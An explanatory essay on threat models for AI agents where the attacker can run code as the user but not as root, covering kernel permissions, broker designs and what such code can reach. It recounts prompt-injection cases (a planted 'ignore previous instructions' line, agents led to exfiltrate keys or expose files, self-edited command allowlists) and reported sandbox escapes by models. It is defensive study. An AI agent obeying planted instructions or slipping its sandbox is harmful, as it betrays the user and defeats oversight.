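# Threat models for AI agents that assume arbitrary code execution but not root privilege

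## User accounts, root and AI agents: the background

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools, run commands and use accounts. Many agents, especially coding assistants, run on a person's own computer and act with that person's authority. Attackers can sometimes take control of an agent, so its designers have to decide how much power to assume an attacker has. They often assume an unprivileged attacker, who can run any program under the agent's user account but controls neither the administrator account nor the core of the operating system. A privileged attacker controls at least one of those two. Some defences work against both kinds of attacker, but many work only against the unprivileged kind because of how operating systems separate users.

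### Accounts, the kernel and root

A process is a running program with its own area of memory. On Unix-like systems, which include Linux and macOS, every process belongs to a user account, normally that of whoever started it. Each file also has an owner, along with permissions that list who may read, change or run it. When a process tries to use a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the process's account against the file's owner and permissions. The kernel also controls the memory, disks and network hardware, which ordinary processes cannot access directly. To open a file or send a message, a process has to make a system call, a request that the kernel either carries out or answers with an error.

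Suppose Alice runs a script that tries to read /etc/shadow, the file where Linux keeps scrambled copies of users' passwords. The script makes a system call to open the file. The process belongs to Alice, and the file's permissions don't include her, so the kernel returns "permission denied". Changing the script can't change this outcome, because the kernel does the check outside the script. But if the same script tries to open Alice's letters, or a file of saved login tokens in her home directory, the kernel opens it because those files are hers. The kernel has no information about whether she wanted the script to read them.

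Root, also called the superuser, is the administrator account, and ordinary permission checks do not restrict it. A process running as root can read the password file, take over other users' processes and, on most ordinary machines, load new code into the kernel. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman complained in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003) that the Unix kernel "differentiates mainly between the superuser and everyone else". Privilege escalation, the step that worries designers most, means gaining more permissions than one was given, and in particular going from an ordinary account to root.

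The processor prevents a process from bypassing the kernel and accessing the hardware directly. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple version of this mechanism, which modern machines elaborate. A register in the processor holds the range of memory that the current program may use, and only a program running with a "privileged state bit" switched on can change that register. A user's program can switch the bit on only with an instruction that also transfers control to the supervisor program (the forerunner of the kernel) at a fixed entry point. System calls on modern machines still work in roughly this way.

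Saltzer and Schroeder also pointed out that the supervisor protects itself with the same hardware that separates one user from another. This avoids the need for a second mechanism, but an attacker who gains control of the supervisor can rewrite the tables that define everyone's limits and at once disable every protection that depends on them.

### How an agent comes to run code

A language model only produces text. The agent runtime is the program that turns this text into action. It launches the model, passes on its tool calls and usually applies the first checks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to use one of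 the tools.

Codex has a tool called "shell" that runs whatever command the model supplies. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model calls the shell tool with the command "cat README.md", which prints the file. The runtime executes the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another call. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

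The kernel treats the agent's processes like any others the user starts. If Alice starts the runtime, then the runtime, its shell and anything the shell starts all run as Alice. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that even when the user approves commands one by one, an approved command "can still write anywhere your user account can". Anthropic's remedy is to turn on a sandbox, which limits the files, network and system functions a program may use and is enforced by something outside that program.

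### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in something the agent reads that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well do so. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to how models work. Programmers were eventually able to fix SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart, whereas a language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

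Hidden instructions can do more harm when an agent has a shell tool. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven attacks on real agents. In one, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys from a settings file and send them out with "ping", a network-testing command that the runtime allowed without asking the user. In another, a web page got the coding agent Devin to start a web server exposing its entire file system and then publish the server's address.

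Designers therefore tend to treat a successful injection as if the attacker were choosing the agent's commands. David C equates the impact with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For an agent with an unrestricted shell, this amounts to arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program within the permissions of some account. Those permissions limit what the attacker can do. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of an injected command to delete every file on the machine. Under an ordinary account, the kernel would refuse to delete the operating system's files but would allow the command to delete Alice's.

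Assuming that the model will obey an attacker may be too pessimistic, since it might refuse. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) measured how often two small open-weights models obeyed injected instructions, with 156 attack episodes for each model and defence. A warning in the prompt reduced obedience from 67% to 65% in the smaller model and from 86% to 55% in the larger one. Marking the untrusted text and adding a second model as a detector reduced it to 12% and 0% respectively.

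A success rate of zero for attacks fixed in advance doesn't show that the problem is solved, because a real attacker can keep rewording. Aljumaily and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of those defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. Larger models may resist better than the two in the experiment. Assuming that injection gives an attacker full control of the commands is still an overestimate, since a hijacked model can misunderstand or refuse its new instructions. Designers accept the overestimate because they can't reliably estimate how much less control an attacker would have.

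### Threat models and what they rest on

A threat model describes what the attacker can do and which of the attacker's goals the design has to block. The assumption that the attacker can run arbitrary code as the agent's user, but not as root, covers only the attacker's abilities, not the goals to block. A threat model could instead assume a weaker or stronger attacker. Abilities beyond those assumed are out of scope, meaning that the designer doesn't promise to protect against them.

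Every such promise depends on a trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the defence to hold. Aljumaily and colleagues list theirs: the monitor that checks tool calls, its policy, the tools' own code, the tracker that follows untrusted data, and the channel through which a human approves actions. Their results don't cover an attacker who has tampered with any of these.

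When the attacker is unprivileged, the trusted base can include the kernel but not files that the agent's account can edit. Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, kept its list of automatically approved commands in a settings file that the agent could modify, and Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an injected prompt could make the agent add commands to the list. They are also wary of including the model itself in the trusted base. If a model judges requests correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% that it misjudges.

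Least privilege, one of two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper that often come up in work on agents, requires every program and user to run with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A developer can work out that set once for a conventional program, but an agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to comment on a specific issue in a project tracker. The agent needs to reach one page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. An agent running under the user's account has all of the user's privileges during both requests.

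Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder's corollary, that the system needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, is hard to satisfy for agents. The kernel checks every attempt to open a file, but it identifies the source as Alice's account whether Alice typed the command or a hijacked model produced it. The runtime can identify the model as the source, but it can inspect only the command, which may start other programs that do things its text doesn't mention. The University of Vermont's 2026 guidance on Claude Code describes this division, with permission rules running inside the agent's own process before a tool starts and the kernel applying the sandbox's file rules to shell commands and all the processes they start.

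### Two precedents: OpenSSH and the browser

Planning for hostile code that lacks root is much older than AI agents. The server for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, needs root to use the machine's private key, check passwords and open a session under the right account, but it also has to process whatever data strangers on the internet send it. In the design that Provos and colleagues replaced, a root process did all of this, so one programming error in handling network data could give a stranger root access.

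They split the work between two processes. A child process handles the network traffic under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty directory in the file system. A parent process, the monitor, keeps root and answers a short list of requests. Like Alice's script, the child cannot read the password database, so it passes the password to the monitor, which replies whether it is correct. The child can also get the monitor to sign data with the private key, but it cannot obtain the key itself. The monitor tracks the stage of the login and shuts down if a request does not belong to that stage. Security engineers use the term "broker" for a separate trusted process like this, which decides which requests to allow and carries them out.

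Provos and colleagues assumed that the attacker would fully control the child process and could make any system call from it. They trusted the monitor and explicitly assumed that the kernel's system-call interface was secure. After the split, about 68% of the code, including libraries, ran without privilege. From this they estimated that two thirds of future errors would not lead to privilege escalation, which holds only if errors are spread evenly through the code. Their review of known flaws is stronger evidence. The split would have contained several flaws that had let attackers become root, some without logging in. Logging in took 0.777 seconds with the split, compared with 0.775 without it. OpenSSH has since made the separation mandatory.

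Once a user has logged in, the child process runs with all of that user's permissions. An attacker who controls it can access the user's files but still doesn't have root. An AI agent on a developer's laptop usually has this same level of access.

Web browsers face a similar problem, because they run code from every site the user visits. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Chromium, the browser that Google Chrome is built on, divides the work between two kinds of process. A rendering engine reads web pages and runs their scripts inside a sandbox, where the operating system blocks nearly every attempt to open a file or other protected object. The browser kernel, which despite its name is an ordinary program running as the user, handles files, the network and the screen. When a page asks for a file to upload, the browser kernel displays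 the file chooser and allows access only to the files the user picks.

Barth and colleagues assume an attacker who has a website, can get the user to visit it, and knows an unpatched flaw that gives arbitrary code execution. The design has to stop that attacker from installing lasting malware, recording keystrokes meant for other programs or stealing files. It relies on the browser kernel and the access checks in Windows, which Chromium's sandbox then ran on. To see how much the design would achieve, they sorted a year's worth of flaws from Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari by where each would have occurred in Chromium. Of 54 that allowed arbitrary code execution, 38 would have been in the sandboxed engine. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, and 8 of those came from poor checking of what the browser passed to system calls, which more sandboxing would not have fixed. All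 three researchers had worked on the browser for Google and did the sorting themselves, and they conceded that counting flaws is an imperfect measure.

The 2008 design left much out of scope, including an attacker who took over the rendering engine and read the user's cookies for every website. This was possible because the engine had authority to act for the whole web, and the developers have since narrowed that authority. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* still assumes an attacker who runs arbitrary code inside the rendering process, but on desktop computers, different sites now run in separate processes. The trusted browser process checks requests against its own record of which site a rendering process serves, so a request that misstates the site should fail. On Android, where resources are tighter, only some sites get their own process, mainly those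 where the user has entered a password.

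## How designers state what the attacker can do

Chromium's designers specified an attacker who can already run any code inside one rendering process. Designers of AI agents make assumptions that vary much more. The attackers in their papers range from one who can only leave a comment for the agent to read to one who controls the whole machine. A guarantee that a hijacked agent won't leak a secret can therefore mean quite different things in two designs.

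### From planted text to physical access

The attackers in this literature form a rough order, each able to do what the one before could and something more.

The weakest attackers can only plant text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who can write to the agent's message channels and to the web pages, files and add-on skills it reads. This attacker also knows the agent's source code and default settings, but has no access to the host or its files. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) likewise describes an attacker who can write any string that the runtime processes, but cannot tamper with the runtime itself.

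An attacker who chooses the agent's tool calls doesn't need the model to obey planted text. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026), a study of lists of forbidden commands, assumes that the attacker dictates the commands the agent proposes and knows the whole list. It also assumes that the attacker has no shell on the host, since a shell would let them bypass the list.

A designer who assumes that the attacker can only plant text is relying on the model not to follow it every time. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) reports an experiment on AgentDojo, a benchmark that sets an agent a task and hides an attacker's instruction in the data its tools return. With every tool available to the agent, the attack succeeded in 48% of runs using gpt-4o-mini, though a stronger model might well follow the hidden instruction less often. When Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call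 the attacker needed, the attack succeeded in 248 of 249 cases.

If an agent has a shell, an attacker who chooses its tool calls is already close to running code. Even a tool that can only run a project's tests will run whatever the attacker has written into them. The next stronger attacker is therefore one who can run any code as the agent's user, without root privilege. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes a login system for agents, describes this attacker without mentioning the model, as "co-resident code" running on the same machine with the same user's privileges, such as the install script of a compromised software package. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a similar attacker. It assumes that a prompt injection has succeeded completely, so the attacker controls the model, the runtime and any code they run. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*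 (2026), which describes a test kit for coding agents, the adversary is the code that the agent writes. That code may try to read the host's files, reach the network, forge its own test result or keep running after its job ends, but the paper excludes kernel exploits.

A privileged attacker has root or controls the kernel. With virtual machines, designers also have to say where the attacker has root. A virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel and root account, so an attacker can have root inside the guest without any authority on the host, the physical machine that runs it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in a guest and assumes that the attacker controls the guest's kernel.

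They also assume a hostile host, which may be working with the agent. Cloud customers worry about this attacker, which MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, identifies as a malicious insider at the cloud provider or an outsider who has gained privileged access to its infrastructure. A host can normally read everything in a guest's memory. Confidential computing uses processor features to prevent this, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as protection against memory attacks by the host's privileged software and system administrators. The host can still deny a guest processor time or memory, so Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* leaves denial of service by the host out of scope.

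*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system for running customers' work on strangers' machines. Its attacker has full physical control of the host, which in effect means everything except the inside of the chip. The attacker cannot break the hardware's cryptography or forge the signed statements the hardware issues to prove what software it has loaded. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks altogether.

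Not every attacker fits this order. Ganesan includes one who runs a server the agent might contact and can observe or replay the traffic it receives. This attacker may have no code on Alice's laptop and no influence over what the agent reads.

### What published designs grant, trust and exclude

Two more designs show how much the exact wording matters. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) divides an agent into a reasoning process, which can only propose actions, and an engine, which checks and carries out the proposals. It assumes that the attacker controls the reasoning process from the start. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) considers agents that manage Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run software under common control) and sums up its central assumption as "we grant the attacker the agent".

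| Design | What the attacker can do | What has to work correctly | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metere | Write any text that the runtime processes | The runtime's process, its root signing keys, the storage for its audit log, cryptography | Tampering with any of these; theft of data that changes nothing; a colluding operator |
| Fokou | Control the reasoning process and propose any action | The engine | Running code on the host outside the agent system; a compromised operating system or engine |
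| Podala Narasimha | Choose every tool call and its arguments; influence the code the agent generates; run a malicious tool server | The cluster's control software, the machines' kernels, the gateway to the tools, the policy engines, the identity provider | Attacks on the model's training; security of the service that hosts the model |
| Commey | Run any code inside the agent's sandbox; plant files in the project beforehand | The kernel and its sandbox, a broker, the author of the policy, the human reviewer | Kernel and sandbox escapes; secrets hidden in permitted traffic; a reviewer who falls for a misleading description |
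| Ganesan | A1: plant text. A2: run code as the same user. A3: operate servers that the agent contacts. A4: control the software image of a cloud sandbox | Secure hardware, the authenticator that holds the keys, the runtime, the identity provider | Administrator or kernel control of a developer's machine; physical attacks; a human who knowingly approves harm |
| Alhindi | First attacker: plant text. Second attacker: run any code in an agent's compartment | The seL4 kernel, the tools, the drivers, the supervisor, the link to the model | Timing leaks and faulty hardware, which seL4's proofs do not cover |
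| Abdollahi and colleagues | Control the agent's guest, including its kernel, and the host | The processor, its firmware, a second guest that enforces the policy | Physical attacks; flaws in the hardware or firmware; denial of service |

Fokou excludes code running on the host, but that exclusion is hard to maintain for a coding agent because the engine runs shell commands on the agent's behalf. If the engine approves a command that builds or tests a project the attacker has edited, the attacker's code runs on the host with whatever permissions the engine gave it. Unless something else confines that code, the design's normal operation lets an attacker who could only propose actions run programs.

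Ganesan treats the four adversaries differently depending on where the agent runs. In the cloud, the attacker may control the whole software image of the agent's sandbox. On a developer's machine, an attacker with kernel control is out of scope. This is because the hardware differs. Confidential computing in the cloud can isolate the agent's code and release keys only to software that matches an expected measurement. The security chip in a typical laptop protects keys but doesn't isolate the programs that use them. Ganesan excludes kernel control on the laptop because the laptop has no good defense against it, not because Ganesan considers it unlikely.

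Podala Narasimha's design trusts the kernel on each machine, but its list of threats includes generated code that exploits a kernel vulnerability. Podala Narasimha reconciles the two by making that trust depend on how strongly a deployment isolates the code, for example by giving it its own guest kernel.

The phrase "run any code" also covers very different situations. Ganesan's A2 can read whatever the user can read, so it can do far more harm than the attackers in Commey's and Alhindi's designs. In Commey's design, the attacker's code can load its own runtime, read its own key and connect to the broker, but it cannot open the project's files, use the network or start another program. Alhindi's compartments run on seL4, a small kernel with machine-checked proofs of its correctness, and an agent there can access only the tools and other agents that the designer grants it.

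### The ambiguity of "software-only"

In research on hardware enclaves, areas that the processor keeps separate from the rest of the machine, a "software-only attacker" can usually do much more than run ordinary programs. The enclave design *CURE* (2020) is meant to withstand "a strong software-only adversary" who can compromise all software, including the operating system, except a small trusted core. This attacker can inject code into the kernel and even into the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. The term rules out physical access but not root privilege, and the paper presents this as the usual assumption in its field. In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a "strong software adversary" likewise controls the host's operating system and may collude with insiders who have administrator access.

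Linux developers have traditionally assumed a weaker attacker. According to Reshetova and Bilbao, the primary attacker in the existing Linux threat model resides in userspace, among the ordinary processes outside the kernel, on trusted hardware. This is close to the unprivileged attacker. Metere uses "software-only" more narrowly still, for application-level attacks such as malicious text, and leaves attacks on the surrounding system to other controls. Metere's statement that a runtime is fully safe from certain "software-only attack classes" is therefore a far weaker claim than it would be in the enclave literature.

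In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) use "software-only" to describe the defence rather than the attacker. They argue that no "software-only architecture" can fully protect a signing key, because the key has to enter ordinary memory at some point and a privileged program can read it there. Their threat model also excludes a compromised kernel. These two positions are consistent only if the privileged program has root but doesn't compromise the kernel. Code without root already can't read a key in another account's memory.

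"Unprivileged attacker" avoids these confusions because it specifies the attacker's permissions. It also helps in judging whether a result from one field applies to another. A defence that holds against someone who controls the operating system should also hold against an unprivileged attacker, but only if the attacker's goal is the same. *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of key storage in Android apps, gives an example. Trusted hardware stops even an attacker with root from copying a key off the device, but that attacker can still use the key there. An unprivileged attacker may also be able to use it, if the system lets their program make the request.

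### What lies within the attacker's reach

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, offer a more exact way to describe an attacker. Their subject is the approval step, where an agent pauses before a consequential action and asks a person to confirm it. They write Reach(A) for the set of positions that an agent A controls:

- the memory of its own process, along with the text the model has been given
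- the tools available to it and the results they return
- any channel or display that it can read from or write to, the user's chat window among them
- the machine it runs on, with whatever credentials are saved there

An approval is independent of the agent if an attacker who controls exactly Reach(A) has only a negligible chance of getting an action executed that an honest user didn't approve. As is normal in cryptography, the definition considers only attackers with a feasible amount of computing power. It also allows actions within the limits of a broader permission that the user has signed. Even a passkey, a cryptographic login key that is normally a strong form of proof, gives no independence if it is stored on the agent's own machine. One-time codes give none either if the agent can read the secret that generates them.

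The idea applies to any defence, not just approvals, and to any attacker. An attacker's reach is everything they can read, write, run or imitate. Kodathala and colleagues include the agent's entire host in that reach, which is more than an unprivileged attacker would have on the same laptop. The difference can decide whether a defence works. One design they compare is a confirmation window that trusted code draws on the agent's machine, which they count as independent of the agent unless the attacker has compromised the host.

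When designers list what an attacker can do, the ability to impersonate another agent is the easiest to overlook. In Commey's design, agents send requests to the broker through a local socket, and any process belonging to the same user can connect to it. The broker can't tell these processes apart by user account alone, so Commey gives each agent its own signing key and has the broker check a signature on every request.

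### Two conditions for an adequate defence

Kodathala and colleagues hold that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who compromises the agent can't produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that executes. Similarly, any defence is adequate against a given attacker only if everything the defence relies on is outside that attacker's reach, and the harmful act has to pass through the defence.

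If the first condition fails, the attacker can alter a component that the defence relies on and make it return whatever result suits them. Amp's editable list of approved commands failed this way. Ganesan treats such controls, which run inside the process they are supposed to constrain, as a distinct class of failure.

A component is outside the attacker's reach if the attacker can't change or impersonate it. Components that have to stay secret, such as keys, must also be unreadable to the attacker, but reading the others is often harmless. Commey's attacker knows the policy, and Metere's has read the source code of every runtime in the comparison.

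The second condition is that the defence must sit on every route from what the attacker can reach to the harm. If it doesn't, the defence may work perfectly and never run. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, warn that a checked route to a model, tool or data store achieves little if the agent keeps "parallel access" to the same thing. A leftover credential, a direct connection to a tool or a file path that bypasses the checks is enough. *Governed MCP* (2026) meets the condition by giving the agent a single entry point to its tools, which runs at a higher privilege than the agent.

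A designer can also put a check at the destination, which makes it less important to know every route in advance. Podala Narasimha sends an agent's requests through a gateway and uses network rules to block any other route to the cluster. A second set of rules sits in the cluster's own control server, which receives every request to change the cluster. Those rules still apply if the agent steals a token and gets around the gateway.

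Both conditions are necessary, but together they aren't sufficient. The attacker's request may reach a check that can't be corrupted and still pass, because the policy allows it or a person has approved it. When Alhindi restricted each agent to the tools its task needed, every attack that still succeeded used only those tools. About half of them used the agent's payment function, which it needed to pay a bill, to send money to the attacker.

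### A publishing token on a laptop

Suppose Alice, whose script couldn't read the password file, maintains a small JavaScript library and distributes it through npm, a public registry of software packages. Her publishing token is in a configuration file in her home directory. It is a bearer credential, so anyone who has a copy can use it. A coding agent runs on the same laptop under her account, and its runtime prompts her for permission before executing any command containing "npm publish". The attacker wants to publish a version of the library that contains malware, which would reach everyone who updates.

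Stealing credentials is a realistic goal. Ganesan describes how the Shai-Hulud worm stole npm and GitHub tokens and used them to republish itself inside packages that its victims maintained. In another attack, malicious versions of the Nx package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using the AI tools installed there to help with the search. Any local process could read those tokens, so the attackers did not need root.

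Alice's arrangement offers some protection against an attacker who can only plant text, because the model has to follow the text and Alice then has to approve the action. An attacker who chooses the tool calls can look for a command that publishes the package without containing the forbidden words, such as one that runs a script with an innocent name.

The unprivileged attacker can bypass the runtime's check. A few lines of code can read the token from the configuration file and send it to another server, and the attacker can publish from there. The second condition fails because no publishing command passes through the runtime, so Alice is never prompted. The first condition may well fail too, because the attacker's code can edit the runtime's program files and settings if they belong to Alice's account.

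Suppose Alice moves the token to a broker that runs under a separate account. The agent can ask the broker to publish, but the broker asks Alice for approval on her phone first. The kernel prevents code running as Alice from reading the broker's files or memory, so the first condition holds against the unprivileged attacker as long as the kernel enforces this. The second condition takes more work, because Alice has to find every route to the registry that bypasses the broker. She may have left a copy of the old token in a backup. Her browser may also still be logged in to the registry, and the attacker might be able to use that session to create a new token.

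An attacker with root can read the broker's files and take the token, so the first condition fails. The attacker couldn't copy a non-exportable key held in the laptop's security chip, but could still have the chip sign requests while controlling the laptop. Alice would be better protected if the registry itself required approval from her phone for each release. The attacker controls neither the registry nor the phone, so even root on the laptop wouldn't be enough to publish without her. Ganesan's design requires this kind of human approval for publishing.

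It would still not protect Alice if the attacker quietly changed her source code before she approved a release. The attacker needs only her account's permissions to change it.

### Why designers exclude root, and what the exclusion can hide

A designer who assumes the attacker has root can't rely on the kernel to keep accounts separate, and has to enforce that separation with something the attacker doesn't control, such as the hypervisor, the processor or another machine. Running a broker under its own account, for example, would no longer protect it. Excluding root makes the problem tractable, because the designer can assume the kernel's checks hold and concentrate on what code can do within them.

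Designers also point to defences that already exist. Fokou leaves compromise of the host to "standard operational security practices" (signed programs, secure deployment and access control on the host). Kernel developers do take responsibility for the boundary that the unprivileged attacker faces. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, treats a bug that lets someone violate the kernel's security principles as a security breach, and one that helps only after an earlier violation as a weakness. In *Documentation*, the message that proposed this text, Tarreau (2026) explains the distinction by saying that automated tools were producing a growing number of security reports, most of them about ordinary bugs.

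The argument from existing defences is weaker on a personal computer. A company may sign its programs and control how they reach its servers, but Fokou's implementation is for a personal workstation, where there may be nobody to do this. If the user's account owns the engine's program file, a malicious install script could replace that file without root. Fokou's exclusion would then cover an unprivileged attack as well as a privileged one.

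Deployability is the most practical reason. Ganesan explicitly aims for the login system to work with existing services and identity providers, since services won't adopt a design that requires them all to switch to a new protocol. Designs with stronger assumptions tend to require more from the user. Abdollahi and colleagues had to modify the firmware of Arm's confidential-computing system and the kernels of both guests, and extending their design to AMD or Intel processors would require those companies' cooperation. Alhindi's agents run on a much smaller and better-verified kernel than Linux, but most existing agent software can't run on it unchanged.

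Attackers aren't limited to the attacks a paper covers, so a defence can stop every attack in its evaluation and still fail in the most likely way if the evaluation left that way out. Abdollahi and colleagues built their system because agents had already escaped from containers and virtual machines. Alhindi cites an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models left their test environment through a flaw in the proxy meant to be their only way out. Kodathala and colleagues exclude sandbox escapes that reach a protected resource without going through their gateway. This assumes the second condition, which anyone deploying the system has to establish separately.

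A threat model can also fail for reasons other than excluding root. Commey describes seven escapes from coding agents' sandboxes. In most of them, the agent left the sandbox intact and wrote a file into the project, which an editor or another tool outside the sandbox later executed. These escapes needed no kernel flaw, so a designer wouldn't have missed them by excluding kernel flaws.

Ruling out an attack does less damage when the designer works out which protections would remain if it happened anyway. Abdollahi and colleagues say that if an attacker compromises their trusted guest, the audit log up to that moment should survive. Ganesan concedes that an administrator on the laptop can defeat the check on which process is requesting a signature, but expects the keys to stay in the hardware and any interruption of the action log to leave a provable gap. A similar admission for Alice's broker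 would be that an attacker who gains root can take the token and publish from anywhere until she revokes it.

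## What code running as the agent's user can reach

Alice's publishing token was easy to steal because it was in a file that her account could read. Without exploiting any flaw in the operating system, an attacker who runs code as Alice can reach much more than that file, including many of the checks that agent developers rely on.

### Files, environment variables, sockets and the network

The attacker can read, change or delete any file that Alice's account can. On a developer's laptop this usually includes source code, documents, saved logins and any programs Alice installed only for herself. Start-up files are especially useful because they let the attacker run code after the agent has finished. Alice's shell runs a script from her home directory each time she opens a terminal, so a line added to that script runs each time too. The attacker can also change the list of directories where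 the shell looks for programs, so that it finds the attacker's program before the real one. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes the same attack on agents, in which a malicious add-on skill substitutes its own program for a trusted tool, and the runtime runs the substitute when it calls the tool by name.

Environment variables are named values in a process's memory that developers often use to pass secret keys to programs. A new process inherits a copy of its parent's variables, as Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* explains. If Alice sets a key before she starts the agent, every command the agent runs receives the key unless the runtime removes it first. On Linux, the attacker can usually also read the starting variables of Alice's other programs, through a file the kernel provides for each process. Deleting a key from a program's variables after the program starts may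 not hide the key, because the file doesn't reflect later changes, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*.

Programs on one machine often communicate through local sockets, which the kernel protects with the same account-based permissions as files. One such socket belongs to ssh-agent, a program (unrelated to AI agents) that holds Alice's private keys and signs with them when she logs in to remote machines. Its manual page, *ssh-agent(1)*, warns that the socket is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". Even if Alice's key file has a passphrase, once she has unlocked the key for ssh-agent, the attacker can request signatures without knowing the passphrase.

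An ordinary account can also open network connections, including to machines that outsiders can't contact. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests IBM ran in 2025, including one on a company's assistant for fixing bugs reported on GitHub. After getting the assistant to run their commands, the testers connected from its container (a restricted environment for running programs) to their own server and used the connection as a remote shell. From there they could reach internal storage that held copies of other repositories. The company's monitoring didn't flag this because the requests came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. An attacker who can run code on a laptop connected to an office network has a similar advantage.

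### Other programs' memory

The processor keeps each process's memory separate, but Linux provides a system call for debuggers, ptrace, that lets one process attach to another and read and change its memory. The kernel's basic test for allowing this, described in the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, is whether the two processes have the same user and group. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* calls this a "particularly troubling weakness" because an attacker who takes over a user's chat program could then extract passwords from that user's browser.

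Yama, an optional part of the kernel, narrows the rule. By default, it lets a process attach only to its descendants, meaning programs it started directly or indirectly. The commands an agent runs are descendants of the runtime, so they can't attach to it. They also can't attach to a browser Alice opened from her desktop, but they could start a new copy of a program and attach to that.

Yama restricts attaching but not reads that the kernel classes as less dangerous, so environment variables remain readable. It also stops protecting a program that moves into a new user namespace, a kernel feature that many sandboxes use to give a program its own set of user identities. According to Linux man-pages, a process outside the namespace, running as the user who created it, has full power over the processes inside. A program that sandboxes itself this way can therefore become more exposed to the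 user's other programs. An administrator can choose a stricter setting that allows attaching only with a special privilege, or one that blocks it entirely.

A program can also have the kernel refuse such access, as ssh-agent does. The attacker then can't read Alice's keys from its memory, but can still request signatures through the socket. Yama also doesn't prevent one of Alice's processes from stopping another, so the attacker can stop a monitoring program that runs under her account.

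On macOS, whether one program can attach to another depends largely on how the target's developer signed it. Most apps distributed outside Apple's store use the hardened runtime, which makes the system refuse such attempts. Windows is more permissive and usually lets ordinary programs open and modify other programs that the same user is running.

### Permissions that belong to applications

Phones give permissions to apps as well as to users, and macOS now partly does the same. Since 2019, an app has needed the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) also lists the camera, microphone, location, contacts and other apps' data as protected. These rules apply on top of ordinary file permissions, and The Eclectic Light Company's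 *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) notes that they cover command-line tools as well as apps with windows.

A coding agent may get around macOS's privacy rules because of the app Alice starts it from. A command-line tool has no window in which to ask for consent, so macOS attributes its requests to the app that launched it. If Alice runs the agent from Terminal, Terminal's permissions apply, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) says that many people give Terminal access to the full disk. The rules also do little to protect files like the one holding Alice's publishing token, because it sits at the top level of her home directory, which is not on Apple's list of protected folders.

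Protection for stored browser logins differs between operating systems. Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024) explains that Chrome encrypts cookies with whatever the operating system offers. On Windows, this was a service that protected data from other users of the machine but would decrypt it for any program running as the logged-in user. On macOS, the Keychain ties a secret to the identity of the app that stored it. In 2024, Google added a similar protection on Windows, using a service with system privileges that checks which application made the request before decrypting.

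Malware running as Alice now has to gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome so that the request appears to come from Chrome. Google says antivirus software is more likely to notice the injection, but doesn't claim to prevent it. The decrypting service is therefore outside an unprivileged attacker's reach, but the attacker may still be able to imitate Chrome.

### What stays out of reach

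Under normal settings, the attacker can't open other accounts' private files, attach to their processes or access kernel memory. System services run as root or under their own accounts. The attacker can send them the requests that any user can send, but can't replace their programs, read their memory or change their settings. Turning Yama off, for example, takes a privilege that Alice's account lacks.

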